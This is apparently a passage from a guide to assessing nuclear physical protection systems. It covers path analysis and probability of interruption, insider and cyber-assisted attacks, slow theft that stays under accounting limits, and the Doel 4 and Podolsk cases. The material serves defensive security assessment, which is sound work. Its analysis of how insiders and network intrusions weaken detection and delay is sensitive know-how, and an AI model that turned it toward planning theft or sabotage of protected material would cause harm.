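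In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath let an insider eliminate detection, delay or both, and let the critical detection point move from one simulated attack to the next. This matters because if an insider unlocked the inner door of the notional path and the analyst left the critical detection point there, the calculated PI would still be 0.99.

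Researchers ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of insider and attack strategy at a hypothetical institute where guards need 700 seconds to respond. On the most vulnerable path, the mean probability of interruption (PI) was 0.83 without an insider. It fell to 0.81 when the insider removed detection, 0.77 when the insider removed delay, and 0.73 when the insider removed both. An attacker with no strategy faced a PI of 0.86, so at this site an insider who removed delay helped the attacker more than perfect knowledge of the layout did.

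Insiders may also weaken a protection element without disabling it, for instance by persuading a guard to cut a search short. Andiwijayakusuma, Asmoro and colleagues (2024), in *Insider Intervention Model in the Sabotage Attack Scenario of a Nuclear Reactor*, therefore added random reduction to an Indonesian extension of EASI. In each simulated attack, the program picks a layer on the worst path at random. It then replaces the delay or PD there with a random value between almost nothing and the original. They compared this with setting the value to zero, again with 100,000 simulations for each case:

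| What the insider does | Mean PI | Share of simulations with PI below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | not given |
| Reduces detection at one layer | 0.79 | 0% |
| Eliminates detection at one layer | 0.78 | 0.04% |
| Reduces delay at one layer | 0.77 | 5% |
| Eliminates delay at one layer | 0.72 | 10% |

Both studies found that losing delay does more harm than losing detection, as it does at the notional inner door. Losing one sensor leaves the others as useful as before, but losing delay leaves less time to respond to an alarm from any sensor earlier on the path. This isn't always true. An insider who removes the delay at the notional fence does almost no harm, and an alarm operator who ignores every alarm brings PI to zero.

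The means in the table are averages over insiders who choose at random, so they understate what a competent insider could do. On the notional path, removing the delay at the fence, the building door or the inner door gives an EASI PI of 0.98, 0.95 or 0.61, respectively. The average is 0.85, but a competent insider would choose the inner door. For a site assessing its defenses against a deliberate attack, the worst simulations are therefore more informative than the mean. In the worst simulations by Andiwijayakusuma and colleagues, PI fell to about 0.2.

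Random reduction is still useful for showing how sensitive a design is to partial failures, but a random number generator sets the size of each reduction, without evidence about what insiders can do. In *Insider threats of Physical Protection Systems in nuclear power plants*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to tie the reductions to actual equipment. Their method, Estimate and Prevention of the Insider Threats (EPIT), combines EASI with failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each device can fail and what would happen if it did. They use the results to decide which staff should have which rights.

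### Finding the most damaging insider

*New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*, a Sandia paper by Duggan and Scharmer, describes another approach, which starts from people's jobs and adapts a path model made for outsiders. Wherever an insider has normal access, the analyst sets both detection and delay to zero. Everywhere else, the insider has to break in like an outsider, so the analyst keeps the ordinary values.

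Sites have too many employees to analyze one by one, so analysts group them by access. Duggan and Scharmer take the groups from the databases that control electronic badges and keys. They merge groups only if the same protection applies to both, and they treat temporary unescorted access as full access. They also assume that everyone with access knows enough to misuse it, so an analyst can't rule out a janitor for not knowing how to operate a reactor.

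On the notional path, suppose that three employees might each help the outside saboteur:

| Insider | What the analyst sets to zero | PI, simple formula | PI, EASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at the building door | Detection and delay at that door | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Technician with access to the inner room | Detection and delay at the inner door | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Operator who assesses all alarms | Detection everywhere | 0 | 0 |

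The alarm operator is the most damaging of the three, despite never going near the target. PD includes alarm assessment, so one person who assesses every alarm can make every sensor ineffective.

Real sites have more roles and targets, so analysts use software for the search. *A new insider vulnerability assessment model*, a 1988 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a program with a built-in list of ways to defeat each safeguard. For each type of insider, the program works out which of these ways are possible, finds the best theft scenario and calculates the overall chance of detection. According to *An Overview of ASSESS* (Al-Ayat, Cousins and Matter, 1989), ASSESS had an insider module that worked similarly, and it also covered hand-off collusion between an insider and an outsider.

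In *Probabilistic Basis and Assessment Methodology For Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Materials*, Durán and Wyss used ASSESS on a hypothetical facility and ranked its staff as threats. The three highest-ranked roles were all ones the site relied on to protect the material. Security police came first because they had all the keys, were often near the material and assessed the alarms. The custodian of the material, who carried out inventories and had access to the records and the tamper-indicating seals, came second. The security police supervisor came third, with more authority but less frequent access to the material.

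The search becomes much harder if two insiders work together, because there are many possible pairs. The IAEA suggests that evaluating the measures that prevent collusion may be better than trying to cover every combination.

### Should a nonviolent insider have a PI at all?

PI is the chance that guards arrive before an adversary finishes. Many insiders face no such deadline, because they can do one part of the job, wait to see whether anyone reacts, and do the next part another day. *Security Modeling and Simulation to Address the Insider Threat*, by Durán, Dominguez and colleagues, simulates a thief who bypasses every physical protection feature by coming to work as usual.

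Durán and Wyss consider path analysis suitable for outsiders and violent insiders, but find its timelines less relevant to other insiders. The IAEA writes that the concept of a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" to insiders. Duggan and Scharmer refuse to calculate either PD or PI for insiders. They argue that protection against insiders consists largely of procedures, such as searches and escorts, which nobody can test often enough to get a reliable probability. Instead, they judge a site by how well its technical and administrative measures together limit an insider's opportunities.

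The objection is strong for an insider who acts alone, but weaker for one who helps outsiders. Once the outsiders reach the fence, they are in a race with the guards, and the analyst only has to estimate how much the insider's help improves their chances. Durán and Wyss also think that existing methods are probably adequate for abrupt theft. Even then, the calculated PI omits the chance that a colleague notices the insider's preparations beforehand, because the calculation starts at the fence.

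For insiders without a deadline, analysts can calculate cumulative detection instead. They list the actions the insider must take and estimate the chance that someone notices each of them. If the chances are independent, then over n actions:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − PD₁) × (1 − PD₂) × … × (1 − PDₙ)

This looks like the simple formula for PI, but there is no critical detection point. Every action counts until the insider has finished, even if the actions are days apart. Suppose a technician has to bring in a prohibited item, take material from a room where a colleague is working, and leave through an exit search. If the PDs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.86.

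Durán and Wyss developed this idea further in *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*. In their model, a check that finds material missing puts the whole facility on alert, which changes the chance of catching the thief at later layers. They take the PDs for such checks from a handbook on human error in nuclear power plants. According to the handbook, someone checking a routine task against written materials misses an error 10 percent of the time, and the second member of a two-person team misses it 50 percent of the time.

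Checks also tend to fail together, because a person who has overlooked something once is likely to overlook it again. If a check would normally miss with probability P, and an earlier check of the same quality has already missed, Durán and Wyss calculate the chance of a second miss as:

(1 + a × P) / (a + 1)

The number a falls as the checks depend more on each other, from 19 for low dependence to 6 for moderate, 1 for high and 0 for complete. If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of errors, 1 percent of all errors get past both. With high dependence, the second check misses 55 percent of the errors the first one missed, so 5.5 percent get past both.

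These estimates are still rough. The handbook's numbers describe honest workers overlooking honest mistakes, and an insider who is hiding something is presumably harder to catch. Cumulative detection also doesn't measure whether the alarm leads to the right person, which can matter a lot, as it did for a Belgian power company in 2014.

### The sabotage of Doel 4

On August 5, 2014, the steam turbine at the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium lost its lubricating oil. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 liters drained in 37 minutes. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that the plant shut down automatically and that the valve through which the oil escaped was undamaged. The Belgian nuclear regulator thought a worker had probably opened it deliberately.

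Ten years later, BRF, Belgium's German-language public broadcaster, reported investigators' finding that someone had opened the valve by hand and turned around the sign next to it, so that it still showed the valve as closed. The turbine ran dry, and the plant couldn't stop it before the shaft seized. Repairs and lost production cost almost 140 million euros. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and the regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public.

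No published path analysis of the event seems to exist, but its broad outline fits the terms of the calculation. Opening the valve set off no alarm, so PD there was effectively zero, and a valve that turns by hand adds hardly any delay. The plant did eventually detect the falling oil level, but by then less time remained than was needed to save the turbine, and armed guards would have made no difference. The false sign could only have made the cause harder to find.

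Investigators never found out who did it, and prosecutors closed the case in 2022. BRF, citing the newspaper *L'Echo*, reports that the plant had not yet properly tailored access rights to individual employees and had too few cameras in the area, which left too many possible suspects. The IAEA counts a nonviolent insider as neutralized only once someone has identified them, so by that standard the response at Doel never succeeded.

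The insider explanation is based on the valve, the access required and the regulator's judgment, since nobody has confessed or claimed responsibility. In a book published for the anniversary, the energy specialist Alex Polfliet recalls two attempts to sabotage pumps at the plant in the weeks before. If the same person was responsible, those attempts would have been chances to detect the insider before the damaging act. Cumulative detection counts such chances, but a timeline starting on August 5 omits them.

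### What the countermeasures restore

The two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present, mainly restores detection. The IAEA wants both people to have a clear view of each other and of the material, and enough training to recognize an unauthorized act. It also advises managers to rotate the pairs, because people who know each other well stop watching each other. Duggan and Scharmer would also give each person a separate key or code, which restores delay because a single insider can no longer open the door.

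Requiring two keys at the hypothetical inner door would restore the 240-second delay and raise the EASI PI from 0.61 back to 0.98, as long as the insider couldn't obtain the second key. With observation alone, PI would average 0.79 if a colleague had a 50 percent chance of noticing the unlocked door and locking it before the attack.

Separation of duties limits how many inputs one person can change. On the notional path, unlocking the inner door leaves PI at 0.61 and doubling the response time leaves it at 0.65, but an insider who can do both lowers it to 0.09. A site can prevent this by ensuring that nobody who holds the key can also direct the guards. It can also require a second person to assess alarms, so that a single operator can't cancel every sensor. For computer systems, the same principle means giving each employee only the privileges the job requires, which also limits what a cyber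 attacker can do with a stolen account.

Some barriers delay insiders as well as outsiders. A lock or restraint close to the material can still delay an insider who has walked through every door, and the IAEA considers such measures effective when the area is under continuous surveillance or has other suitable means of detection. If the insider needs a special tool to defeat the lock or restraint, bringing the tool to work creates another chance of detection. Backup equipment in a different place delays sabotage because the insider has to disable both sets.

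Reliability programs don't restore detection, delay or response. They include background checks before hiring, regular reassessments, drug and alcohol tests, and help for employees with money or health problems. Their purpose is to reduce the number of insiders who attempt anything. This affects a term outside PI, which appears in the risk equation used by Charlton and Hawila (2015), in *Nuclear Security Risk Evaluation Using Adversary Pathway Analysis Methodology*:

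R = PA × (1 − PI × PN) × C

R is the risk, PA is the probability of an attack, PN is the probability of neutralization, and C is the consequence if the adversary succeeds. (PA here is unrelated to the PA in EASI.)

If the guards always win once they arrive, unlocking the notional inner door raises the chance that an attack succeeds from about 2 percent to 39 percent. A reliability program would have to make such attacks about 20 times rarer to bring the risk back to its earlier level. It might do so, but the IAEA considers preventive measures hard to evaluate quantitatively, and a site that measures its security by PI alone does not count them.

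## Why does timely detection fail against slow theft?

Path analysis fits insiders worst when they commit protracted theft, taking small amounts many times instead of everything at once (abrupt theft). The IAEA points out that each amount can be too small for the site's measurements or exit detectors to register.

An insider may hide small amounts of material on site and remove them all together later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing Vulnerable Paths and Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), part of a training course on insiders, calls this protracted diversion. The IAEA also warns that small amounts can add up to a higher category of material. Someone who repeatedly takes Category III quantities could end up with as much as a site would normally keep in a hardened room.

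### Continuous and discontinuous timelines

An abrupt theft has a continuous timeline, which the Sandia course calls a "foot race". In the course's example, a technician enters a protected area and then a bunker as part of the job, takes a package (60 seconds), leaves the bunker (60 seconds) and gets the package past the site boundary (90 seconds). The technician has permission to enter, so the timeline starts only when they begin taking the package. If a colleague notices the theft halfway through that step, the technician still needs 180 seconds to finish. Guards who need 150 seconds to respond can arrive in time, but an alarm at either of the later steps would be too late.

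The response time is harder to estimate for an insider than for an intruder, because the colleague has to realize that something is wrong and then reach the guards. The course's estimates range from 140 to 380 seconds. The probability of interruption (PI) is high at 140 seconds but zero at 380, because the whole theft takes only 210 seconds from the moment the technician reaches for the package. Guards may also go to the wrong place, because they would normally head for the target against an outsider, but an insider may already be on the way to an exit.

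A protracted theft is discontinuous and may span months, with the insider handling the material during work and going home each day. Authorized acts don't trigger a response, nor do unauthorized acts that nobody notices. An analyst could still add up the task times, but the total might be only a few minutes, and comparing it with the response time would mean little because guards won't respond, however quickly they could arrive, if nobody calls them.

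### Cumulative detection

Repetition does give the site more chances to notice something. The formula for cumulative detection from the previous section becomes simpler when the thief repeats the same act. If there are n independent removals, each with a probability p of detection, then:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a thief wants five units of material. An exit detector has a 0.5 probability of catching someone who carries out all five units at once, but only a 0.05 probability of catching someone who carries out one. (The units are arbitrary, but the two probabilities come from an exercise by Sandia National Laboratories.) If the thief takes one unit at a time, the probability of being caught during the five trips is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, less than half the risk of taking everything at once. The thief could make 13 one-unit trips before the cumulative risk passed 0.5.

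A slow theft also lasts long enough for other measures to detect it. Suppose the site takes three inventories during the theft, each with a 0.3 chance of revealing a loss. The chance that all five exit checks and all three inventories miss the theft is 0.95⁵ × 0.7³ = 0.27, so the chance of detection rises to about 0.73. The inventories alone would give 0.66.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. If a detector can't sense amounts below some threshold, a thief can stay below it every time, so p is zero and repetition doesn't improve the chance of detection. Inventories can also share a weakness, for example if the same person always does them in the same way. With the high dependence that Durán and Wyss assume for some repeated human checks, the second inventory would miss 85 percent of the losses that the first one missed, and the third would miss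 92.5 percent of the losses that both had missed. The chance of detection would fall from 0.73 to 0.57.

### How much has gone by the time of the alarm?

Even with independent checks, 0.73 is not a PI, because an alarm may come after some or all of the material has left. Suppose that the inventories follow the first, third and fifth removals, and that an exit alarm stops the removal that sets it off. The possible outcomes are:

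| Units already gone at the first alarm | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| No alarm | 0.27 |

The site keeps all of its material in only 5 percent of cases, so cumulative detection is a very misleading measure if losing a single unit would be a disaster. It is more useful if the thief needs a larger goal quantity, such as enough material for a weapon. Detection is then timely if it comes before the thief has taken that quantity. If the goal quantity is five units, the probability that the alarm comes before the fifth unit leaves is 0.62.

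The Sandia course combines both kinds of deadline in its example of protracted diversion. It assumes that an insider who has collected less than the goal quantity will give up once identified, so detection alone is enough. On the last visit the insider has the full amount and may turn violent, so guards have to arrive in time. Each visit includes two steps with a 5 percent chance of detection:

| Visits needed | Chance of detection before the last visit | PI if guards need 90 s | PI if guards need 150 s |
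|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Cutting the guards' response time by a minute raises the probability of interruption (PI) by only two or three percentage points. Forcing the insider to make twice as many visits raises it by about 25 points. A more sensitive detector could force those extra visits even if it never caught anyone, because the insider would have to take less each time to avoid setting it off.

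Assuming detection is enough seems reasonable in this example because the hidden material is still on site. If the insider has been taking material home, identifying the insider doesn't by itself recover what was already taken.

### Accounting checks as sensors

Detecting a slow theft depends heavily on material accounting and control (the records, measurements and custody rules that show whether material is missing). Staff compare the recorded amount with what they can count, weigh or measure. A plant that processes powders or liquids expects some difference because material collects in pipes and ducts, as Camp explains in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. The site therefore sets a limit on the losses it considers normal, and a thief may be able to keep the thefts below it.

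Durán and Wyss give a representative schedule of daily administrative checks, a reconciliation of forms every three days, a physical inventory every 30 days and a government audit every year. They treat each check as a sensor that can put the site on alert.

This turns insider theft back into a race, with the accounting checks in place of the guards. For each layer of the site, the chance of timely detection is:

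Timely detection = Σ Dₙ × Sₙ

Dₙ is the chance that a check first reveals the loss on day n, and Sₙ is the chance that the material is still inside the layer at that point. The analyst multiplies Dₙ by Sₙ for each day on which the thief might act, then adds up the products.

For D, Durán and Wyss use the human error rates from the previous section, including the tendency of checks to fail together. Suppose a daily checker has a 10 percent chance of missing a loss on the first day. With high dependence, if the checker misses it seven days in a row, the chance of missing it on the eighth is more than 99 percent.

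Repeated checks can be much more likely to detect a theft in time if they are independent. If each daily check has a 2 percent chance of revealing a loss, independent checks give about a 26 percent chance of timely detection over a month, assuming the thief is equally likely to move the material on any day. If one miss guaranteed that all later checks would miss too, the chance would stay at 2 percent.

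Durán and Wyss then analyze a site with four checks: two daily, one every three days and one every two weeks. The thief has five days to get the material out of the inner layer and another five to get it out of the outer layer. They vary who does the daily checks:

| Who does the daily checks | Timely detection, inner layer | Site recovers the material | Material gets out, site on alert | Material gets out, nobody aware |
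|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest employee does both | 0.98 | 0.746 | 0.245 | 0.009 |
| The thief does both | 0.57 | 0.583 | 0.272 | 0.145 |
| The thief does one, an honest employee the other | 0.97 | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.009 |

When the thief falsifies both daily checks, the only useful check in the first five days comes on day 3 and has a detection probability of 0.95. There is a 40 percent chance that the material has already left the inner layer by then, so the probability of timely detection is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If somebody else does one of the daily checks and the thief falsifies only the other, the chance of an unnoticed loss falls from 14.5 percent to 0.9 percent.

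Durán and Wyss also add the chance of recovery to the chance of an alert, which gives 0.991 with an honest checker. This sum is the chance that the site detects the theft, which is much higher than the chance that it stops the theft. Their results fit a site where each physical check catches the thief 2 percent of the time normally and 50 percent of the time during an alert. In about a quarter of the thefts, the site detects that material is missing but the thief still gets it out.

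Over a longer period, dependence between the checks makes them less effective. From day 15 to day 25, the four checks together have at most a 6 percent chance each day of detecting a loss they have missed so far. Durán and Wyss recommend adding checks during such periods or making the existing ones less dependent, for instance by having different people do them.

The example follows one quantity of material that moves out in stages. To model a thief who takes a little each week, an analyst would also have to estimate how the chance of noticing the loss grows with the amount missing. Durán and colleagues later built the method into a proof-of-concept computer simulation of a hypothetical vault. It used a ten-day window for each stage of the theft and a daily accounting check.

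### The theft at Podolsk

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe the theft as the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that was significant for the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Insider Threats*, a handbook of case studies (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), describes how Smirnov stole uranium from the laboratory where his job was to weigh it, account for it and hand it out to research teams. He made an estimated 25 to 30 removals over about three and a half months. The laboratory allowed for irretrievable losses of around 3 percent. By working carefully, Smirnov could keep the real losses lower and take about 1 percent a month without unbalancing the books. The laboratory apparently had no two-person rule or remote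 surveillance, and its exits had no radiation detectors.

Smirnov gave his own account in *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview with the American documentary series Frontline (the title gets his first name wrong). His salary had not kept up with inflation, and he hoped to make at most $500, enough for a new refrigerator and stove. He had read in a newspaper about a theft of 1,200 grams, and he stopped when he thought he had enough. He remembered no close calls. The police arrested him at a railway station because he was standing with neighbors they suspected of stealing batteries, and they learned about the uranium only when he told them.

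Comparing task times with response times would have been useless here, because no alarm ever triggered a response. A cumulative detection calculation would also have been misleading if its inputs were optimistic. A 5 percent chance of detection per removal gives a 72 percent chance over 25 removals, but the real chance was probably close to zero because the removals all relied on the same weaknesses. The accounting checks were no more independent than the exit checks, because the thief kept the accounts.

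Other Russian plants had similar problems. *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security* (Mytsykov, 1995) describes reviews by Russia's General Prosecutor, for whom Mytsykov worked. At Mayak, which handled tons of material, normal losses ranged from 0.08 to 0.85 percent. That is 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms per metric ton, while the strictest category of protection begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium. At another site, a storekeeper stole 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium. Because the store had not taken an inventory, investigators couldn't establish whether it was short of material.

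Even weak exit checks might have stopped Smirnov. If random searches had given guards an independent 10 percent chance of finding the uranium on each trip, they would have had a 93 percent chance of catching him within 25 trips. They would more likely than not have caught him by the seventh trip, with about a third of a kilogram already gone. Mytsykov describes a test at another plant in which guards let through one in two or three people carrying test material. That is a poor result against an abrupt theft, but guards who caught even half of the attempts would almost certainly have caught someone who tried 25 times, provided they checked him each time and didn't keep making the same mistake.

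Camp thinks a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have helped detect the theft or prevented it. She also suggests a tighter limit on unexplained losses. The IAEA recommends basing such limits on the amount needed for a nuclear weapon, but Camp argues that even a few grams in the hands of a terrorist group could be an unacceptable risk.

The Podolsk case doesn't seem unusual in going unnoticed. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research center, summarizes work by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone covertly took bulk material and nobody knew it was missing. Other slow thefts may still be undiscovered, so the known cases can't show how often accounting checks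 fail.

### Recovery after a late alarm

If detection comes too late to stop the removals, the site and the police can still try to get the material back. The IAEA includes locating and recovering material among the measures against insiders. Smirnov kept the uranium in a jar on his balcony for months and had no buyer, so a search might well have succeeded if Luch had known anything was missing. An inventory that reveals a loss a month late is therefore still useful. Recovery removes the danger if the authorities find all of the uranium, but if someone has slowly copied model weights, recovering one copy could leave others elsewhere.

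The police found the uranium before Luch had lost a goal quantity, so by that standard they were not too late. Smirnov said that a bomb would have required several times what he had taken. But he had stopped by choice, and a buyer might have combined his uranium with material from other sites, even if no single site had lost a goal quantity.

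## How is a cyber attack on alarms, doors and cameras added to the calculation?

In a blended attack, the cyber attacker may prepare for months, but the outsiders still have to finish before the guards arrive. Analysts can therefore calculate the probability of interruption (PI) by changing the inputs, as they do when an insider helps. A cyber attack is harder to model than an insider's help because one network intrusion can change many inputs at once, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely the intrusion is to succeed.

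Wyss, Sholander and colleagues, in *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, call a physical attack aided by a cyber attack a "cyber-enabled physical attack". In their example, a 12-foot wall has a computer-controlled gate. An intruder can bring a large accomplice who can boost them over the wall, or a technically skilled one who can open the gate remotely, and will presumably choose whichever is more likely to work.

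### What the digital parts do

Sensors and cameras used to be mostly analog, but many are now digital devices on a network. Porter, Masica and Porter (2015), in *Physical Protection Systems and the Cyber Security Component*, point out that security technicians usually still support the sensors, badge readers and cameras, while IT staff support the network. The two groups tend to talk only when there is an upgrade, a fault or an obvious gap.

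The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* lists what such a network may connect, from sensors and electromagnetic door locks to the servers and workstations of the central alarm station. Each part affects one or more inputs to the calculation:

| Digital part | Possible effect of a cyber attack | Input that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, or a controller serving several sensors | No alarm when someone crosses | Probability of detection (PD) falls at each sensor affected |
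| Camera | The operator sees nothing, or a false picture | PD falls, because it includes assessment |
| Alarm server or display | Alarms never reach the operator | PD falls everywhere |
| Electronic lock or badge system | A door opens at once | Delay falls, and PD may fall if the entry looks authorized |
| Radio or telephone link | Guards hear late, or not at all | Response time rises, or the probability of communication (PC) falls |

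Some effects fit more than one row. If the cameras fail and a guard has to walk to the fence to check an alarm, the site may keep most of its PD but respond more slowly. A delay anywhere between the sensor and the guards adds to the response time. *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling* (Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) allows 10 seconds for the alarm station to process a first report and 5 seconds for a commander to decide what to do, even when everything is working.

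Encryption protects signals, but the IAEA warns that encrypting and decrypting them can delay communication significantly, and asks designers to weigh this risk. It also recommends a second communication path of a different kind, so that an adversary has to defeat both. If each path works 90 percent of the time and they fail independently, PC rises from 0.9 to 0.99. That improvement would be lost if both paths ran through the same network switch and an attacker controlled it.

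The wiring also affects who can carry out the attack. *Cyber-Physical Blended Attacks* (Moosir, 2024) assumes a fully wired protection system, in which case a cyber attack on the sensors has to take place on site. The cyber attacker at such a site may well be an insider or need one.

### Cyber attacks on the notional path

On the notional path, sensors at the fence, the building door and the inner door have PDs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Guards need 200 seconds to respond, and a saboteur who reaches the inner door needs another 360 seconds to finish. Suppose that a cyber attack succeeds and that nobody notices it before the outsiders arrive:

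| Effect of the cyber attack | Critical detection point | PI, simple formula | PI, EASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inner door | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Guards alerted 60 s late | Inner door | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Fence and building-door sensors blinded | Inner door | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Inner door's electronic lock opened | Building door | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| All alarms suppressed at the display | None | 0 | 0 |

Disabling the two outer sensors in a cyber attack leaves only the one at the inner door. It detects 90 percent of saboteurs, and guards alerted there arrive in time with a probability of 0.944, so EASI gives a probability of interruption (PI) of 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.85. Opening the electronic lock through a cyber attack gives the same PI as having an insider leave the door unlocked, because both save the saboteur 240 seconds.

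The last row assumes that the display looks normal, so the operators don't know to post guards at the doors.

*Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system under a cyber-physical attack* (Tavares, Albuquerque and Giozza, 2022) does this kind of calculation for an invented Brazilian research institute. Five attackers want to sabotage its reactor, and guards need 150 seconds to respond. On the 36 paths to the target, the critical detection point is in the protected area around the reactor building, so an alarm at the building itself comes too late.

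Tavares and colleagues model a cyber attacker who makes the cameras around the protected area show a normal scene. They assume that this cuts the probability of detection (PD) at the area's double fence from 0.8 to 0.02, because only patrols and watchtowers can still spot anyone. System effectiveness (PE) on the weakest path falls from 0.90 to 0.54. These figures imply that the measures further out detect a little over half of intruders on that path, and that after the cyber attack almost nothing else at the site detects them in time.

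The fall in PD to 0.02 is probably too steep, because the double fence also has infrared sensors that the cyber attack doesn't affect. Their alarms would still reach the operators, who would see an empty fence on screen and perhaps blame an animal. But repeated alarms with nothing on camera might lead an operator to send someone to look. If operators treated half of these alarms as real, PD would be 0.4 and PE about 0.72, provided the extra checking didn't slow the response. The study also uses a probability of neutralization (PN) of 0.99, taken from a case with 12 responders, although the institute has 10. This affects both PE figures in the same way and hardly changes the comparison.

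Tavares and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study, in which PE was 0.64 when someone opened an emergency door. Losing the cameras therefore did more harm than losing the door, but the reverse was true on the notional path and in the insider studies. Which loss is worse depends on how much detection the site still has before its critical detection point.

### Why separate assessments miss the worst case

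The outsiders might have help from a cyber attacker and an insider at the same time. On the notional path, suppose that the cyber attacker blinds the fence and building-door sensors while an insider helps in one of the ways described earlier:

| Insider's help | Insider alone, EASI | With both outer sensors blinded, simple formula | With both outer sensors blinded, EASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
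| Inner door's alarm ignored | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner door unlocked | 0.61 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Response time doubled | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

With the inner door unlocked, an alert there gives guards only a 0.127 chance of arriving in time, so PI is 0.9 × 0.127 = 0.11.

A cyber security team that looked only at the two outer sensors would find that losing them lowers PI by 0.13, because the inner door still provides a good, timely alarm. A team studying insiders would find that unlocking the inner door lowers PI by 0.37, because the outer sensors still give early warning. Subtracting both losses from the original PI would give about 0.48. The true PI if both attacks happen together is far lower, because each team assumes that the protection removed in the other team's scenario still works.

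Separate assessments can also rank the insiders in the wrong order. Ignoring the alarm at the inner door looks like the least harmful of the three kinds of help when it is assessed on its own, but it becomes the most harmful once the outer sensors are blind, because that alarm is the only one left.

According to Wyss and colleagues, separate teams usually analyze physical and cyber security, write separate reports, and leave different departments to fix the problems. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes a prototype tool that puts both kinds of security on one map. The map represents rooms and parts of the computer network as areas, and the connections between them have safeguards, each with a PD and a delay. A simulated adversary can cross from a room to a network and back. For example, entering the server that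 controls access may open every password-controlled lock in the building. The adversary moves stealthily until detected, then as fast as possible while the simulation counts down the response time.

MacDonald and colleagues tried the tool on critical infrastructure, starting with an electrical substation. One site was much better protected than its operators had thought, because its alarm and access control systems were separate. On the notional path, if a single network ran the two outer sensors and the inner door's lock, a cyber attacker who controlled it could bring PI down to 0.11 without any insider. In nuclear guidance, computer security zones are groups of systems that trust one another, and part of their purpose is to divide up such a network.

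### Adding the chance that the cyber attack succeeds

These results all assume that the cyber attack works. In a 2005 Sandia report, *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, Gordon and Wyss tried to include the chance that it fails. They used an invented site with a fence, an entrance portal and a vault, where two computer networks control some of the sensors and barriers. The attacker can attack one network, both or neither before entering physically. They set PN to 1, so PE equals PI.

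Their bounding approach removes every element that the compromised network controls, then runs EASI on what is left. The result is PEP, the effectiveness of the remaining physical protection. PEC is the chance that the cyber protection keeps the attacker out. The attacker has to defeat both, so:

PE = 1 − (1 − PEP) × (1 − PEC)

On the notional path, opening the inner door's lock gives a PEP of 0.61. If the network keeps out half of all cyber attackers, PE is 1 − 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.80. The analyst repeats this calculation for each combination of networks and for a purely physical attack. The attacker's best choice is the option with the lowest PE.

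Gordon and Wyss's expected-value approach keeps each element but lowers its detection and delay values. If the network withstands an attack with probability PEC, and a successful attack reduces the element's values to zero, each expected value is PEC times the original. In one example, a fence has a PD of 0.3, takes one minute to cross and depends on a network with a PEC of 0.25. The analyst enters a PD of 0.075 and a crossing time of 15 seconds into EASI, which calculates PE directly.

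Gordon and Wyss preferred the bounding approach, mainly because it shows what happens when an element is gone, so a site can see which elements matter most and avoid spending money on the others. The bounding approach also includes the purely physical attack, so it shows when an attacker would skip the cyber attack. On the notional path, this happens once the network blocks about 95 percent of attempts to open the lock. The expected-value approach leaves out the purely physical attack, and Gordon and Wyss found that its results were sometimes above and sometimes below those of the bounding approach.

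Averaging also creates situations that cannot occur. With a PEC of 0.5, the expected-value approach would give the notional inner door a delay of 120 seconds, half its real value, and EASI would then give a PE of 0.93. But the door is either locked, with a PE of 0.98, or open, with a PE of 0.61, which average to 0.79. The expected-value approach makes the site look much safer than it is because a 120-second delay would leave the guards just enough time on average.

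### What if the cyber attack fails?

A weakness of the bounding formula is that it counts every failed cyber attack as a win for the site, as if the attackers always gave up afterward. Gordon and Wyss assume that attackers know whether the cyber attack has worked before they start the physical one, so the attackers could give up or go in anyway. Two years later, Wyss and colleagues stated that an adversary who fails at one stage can still try a purely physical or purely cyber attack. But they continued to multiply the two chances of success, and compared the result with those other attacks as separate options.

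If a failed cyber attacker always goes ahead physically, the formula becomes:

PE = PEC × PE(physical only) + (1 − PEC) × PEP

The difference is small at a site with strong physical protection and large at a weak one. The table below applies both formulas to the lock on the notional inner door, with the original response time and with the slower one:

| Response time | PEC | PE, physical attack only | PE, bounding formula | PE if attackers go in anyway |
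|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 s | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
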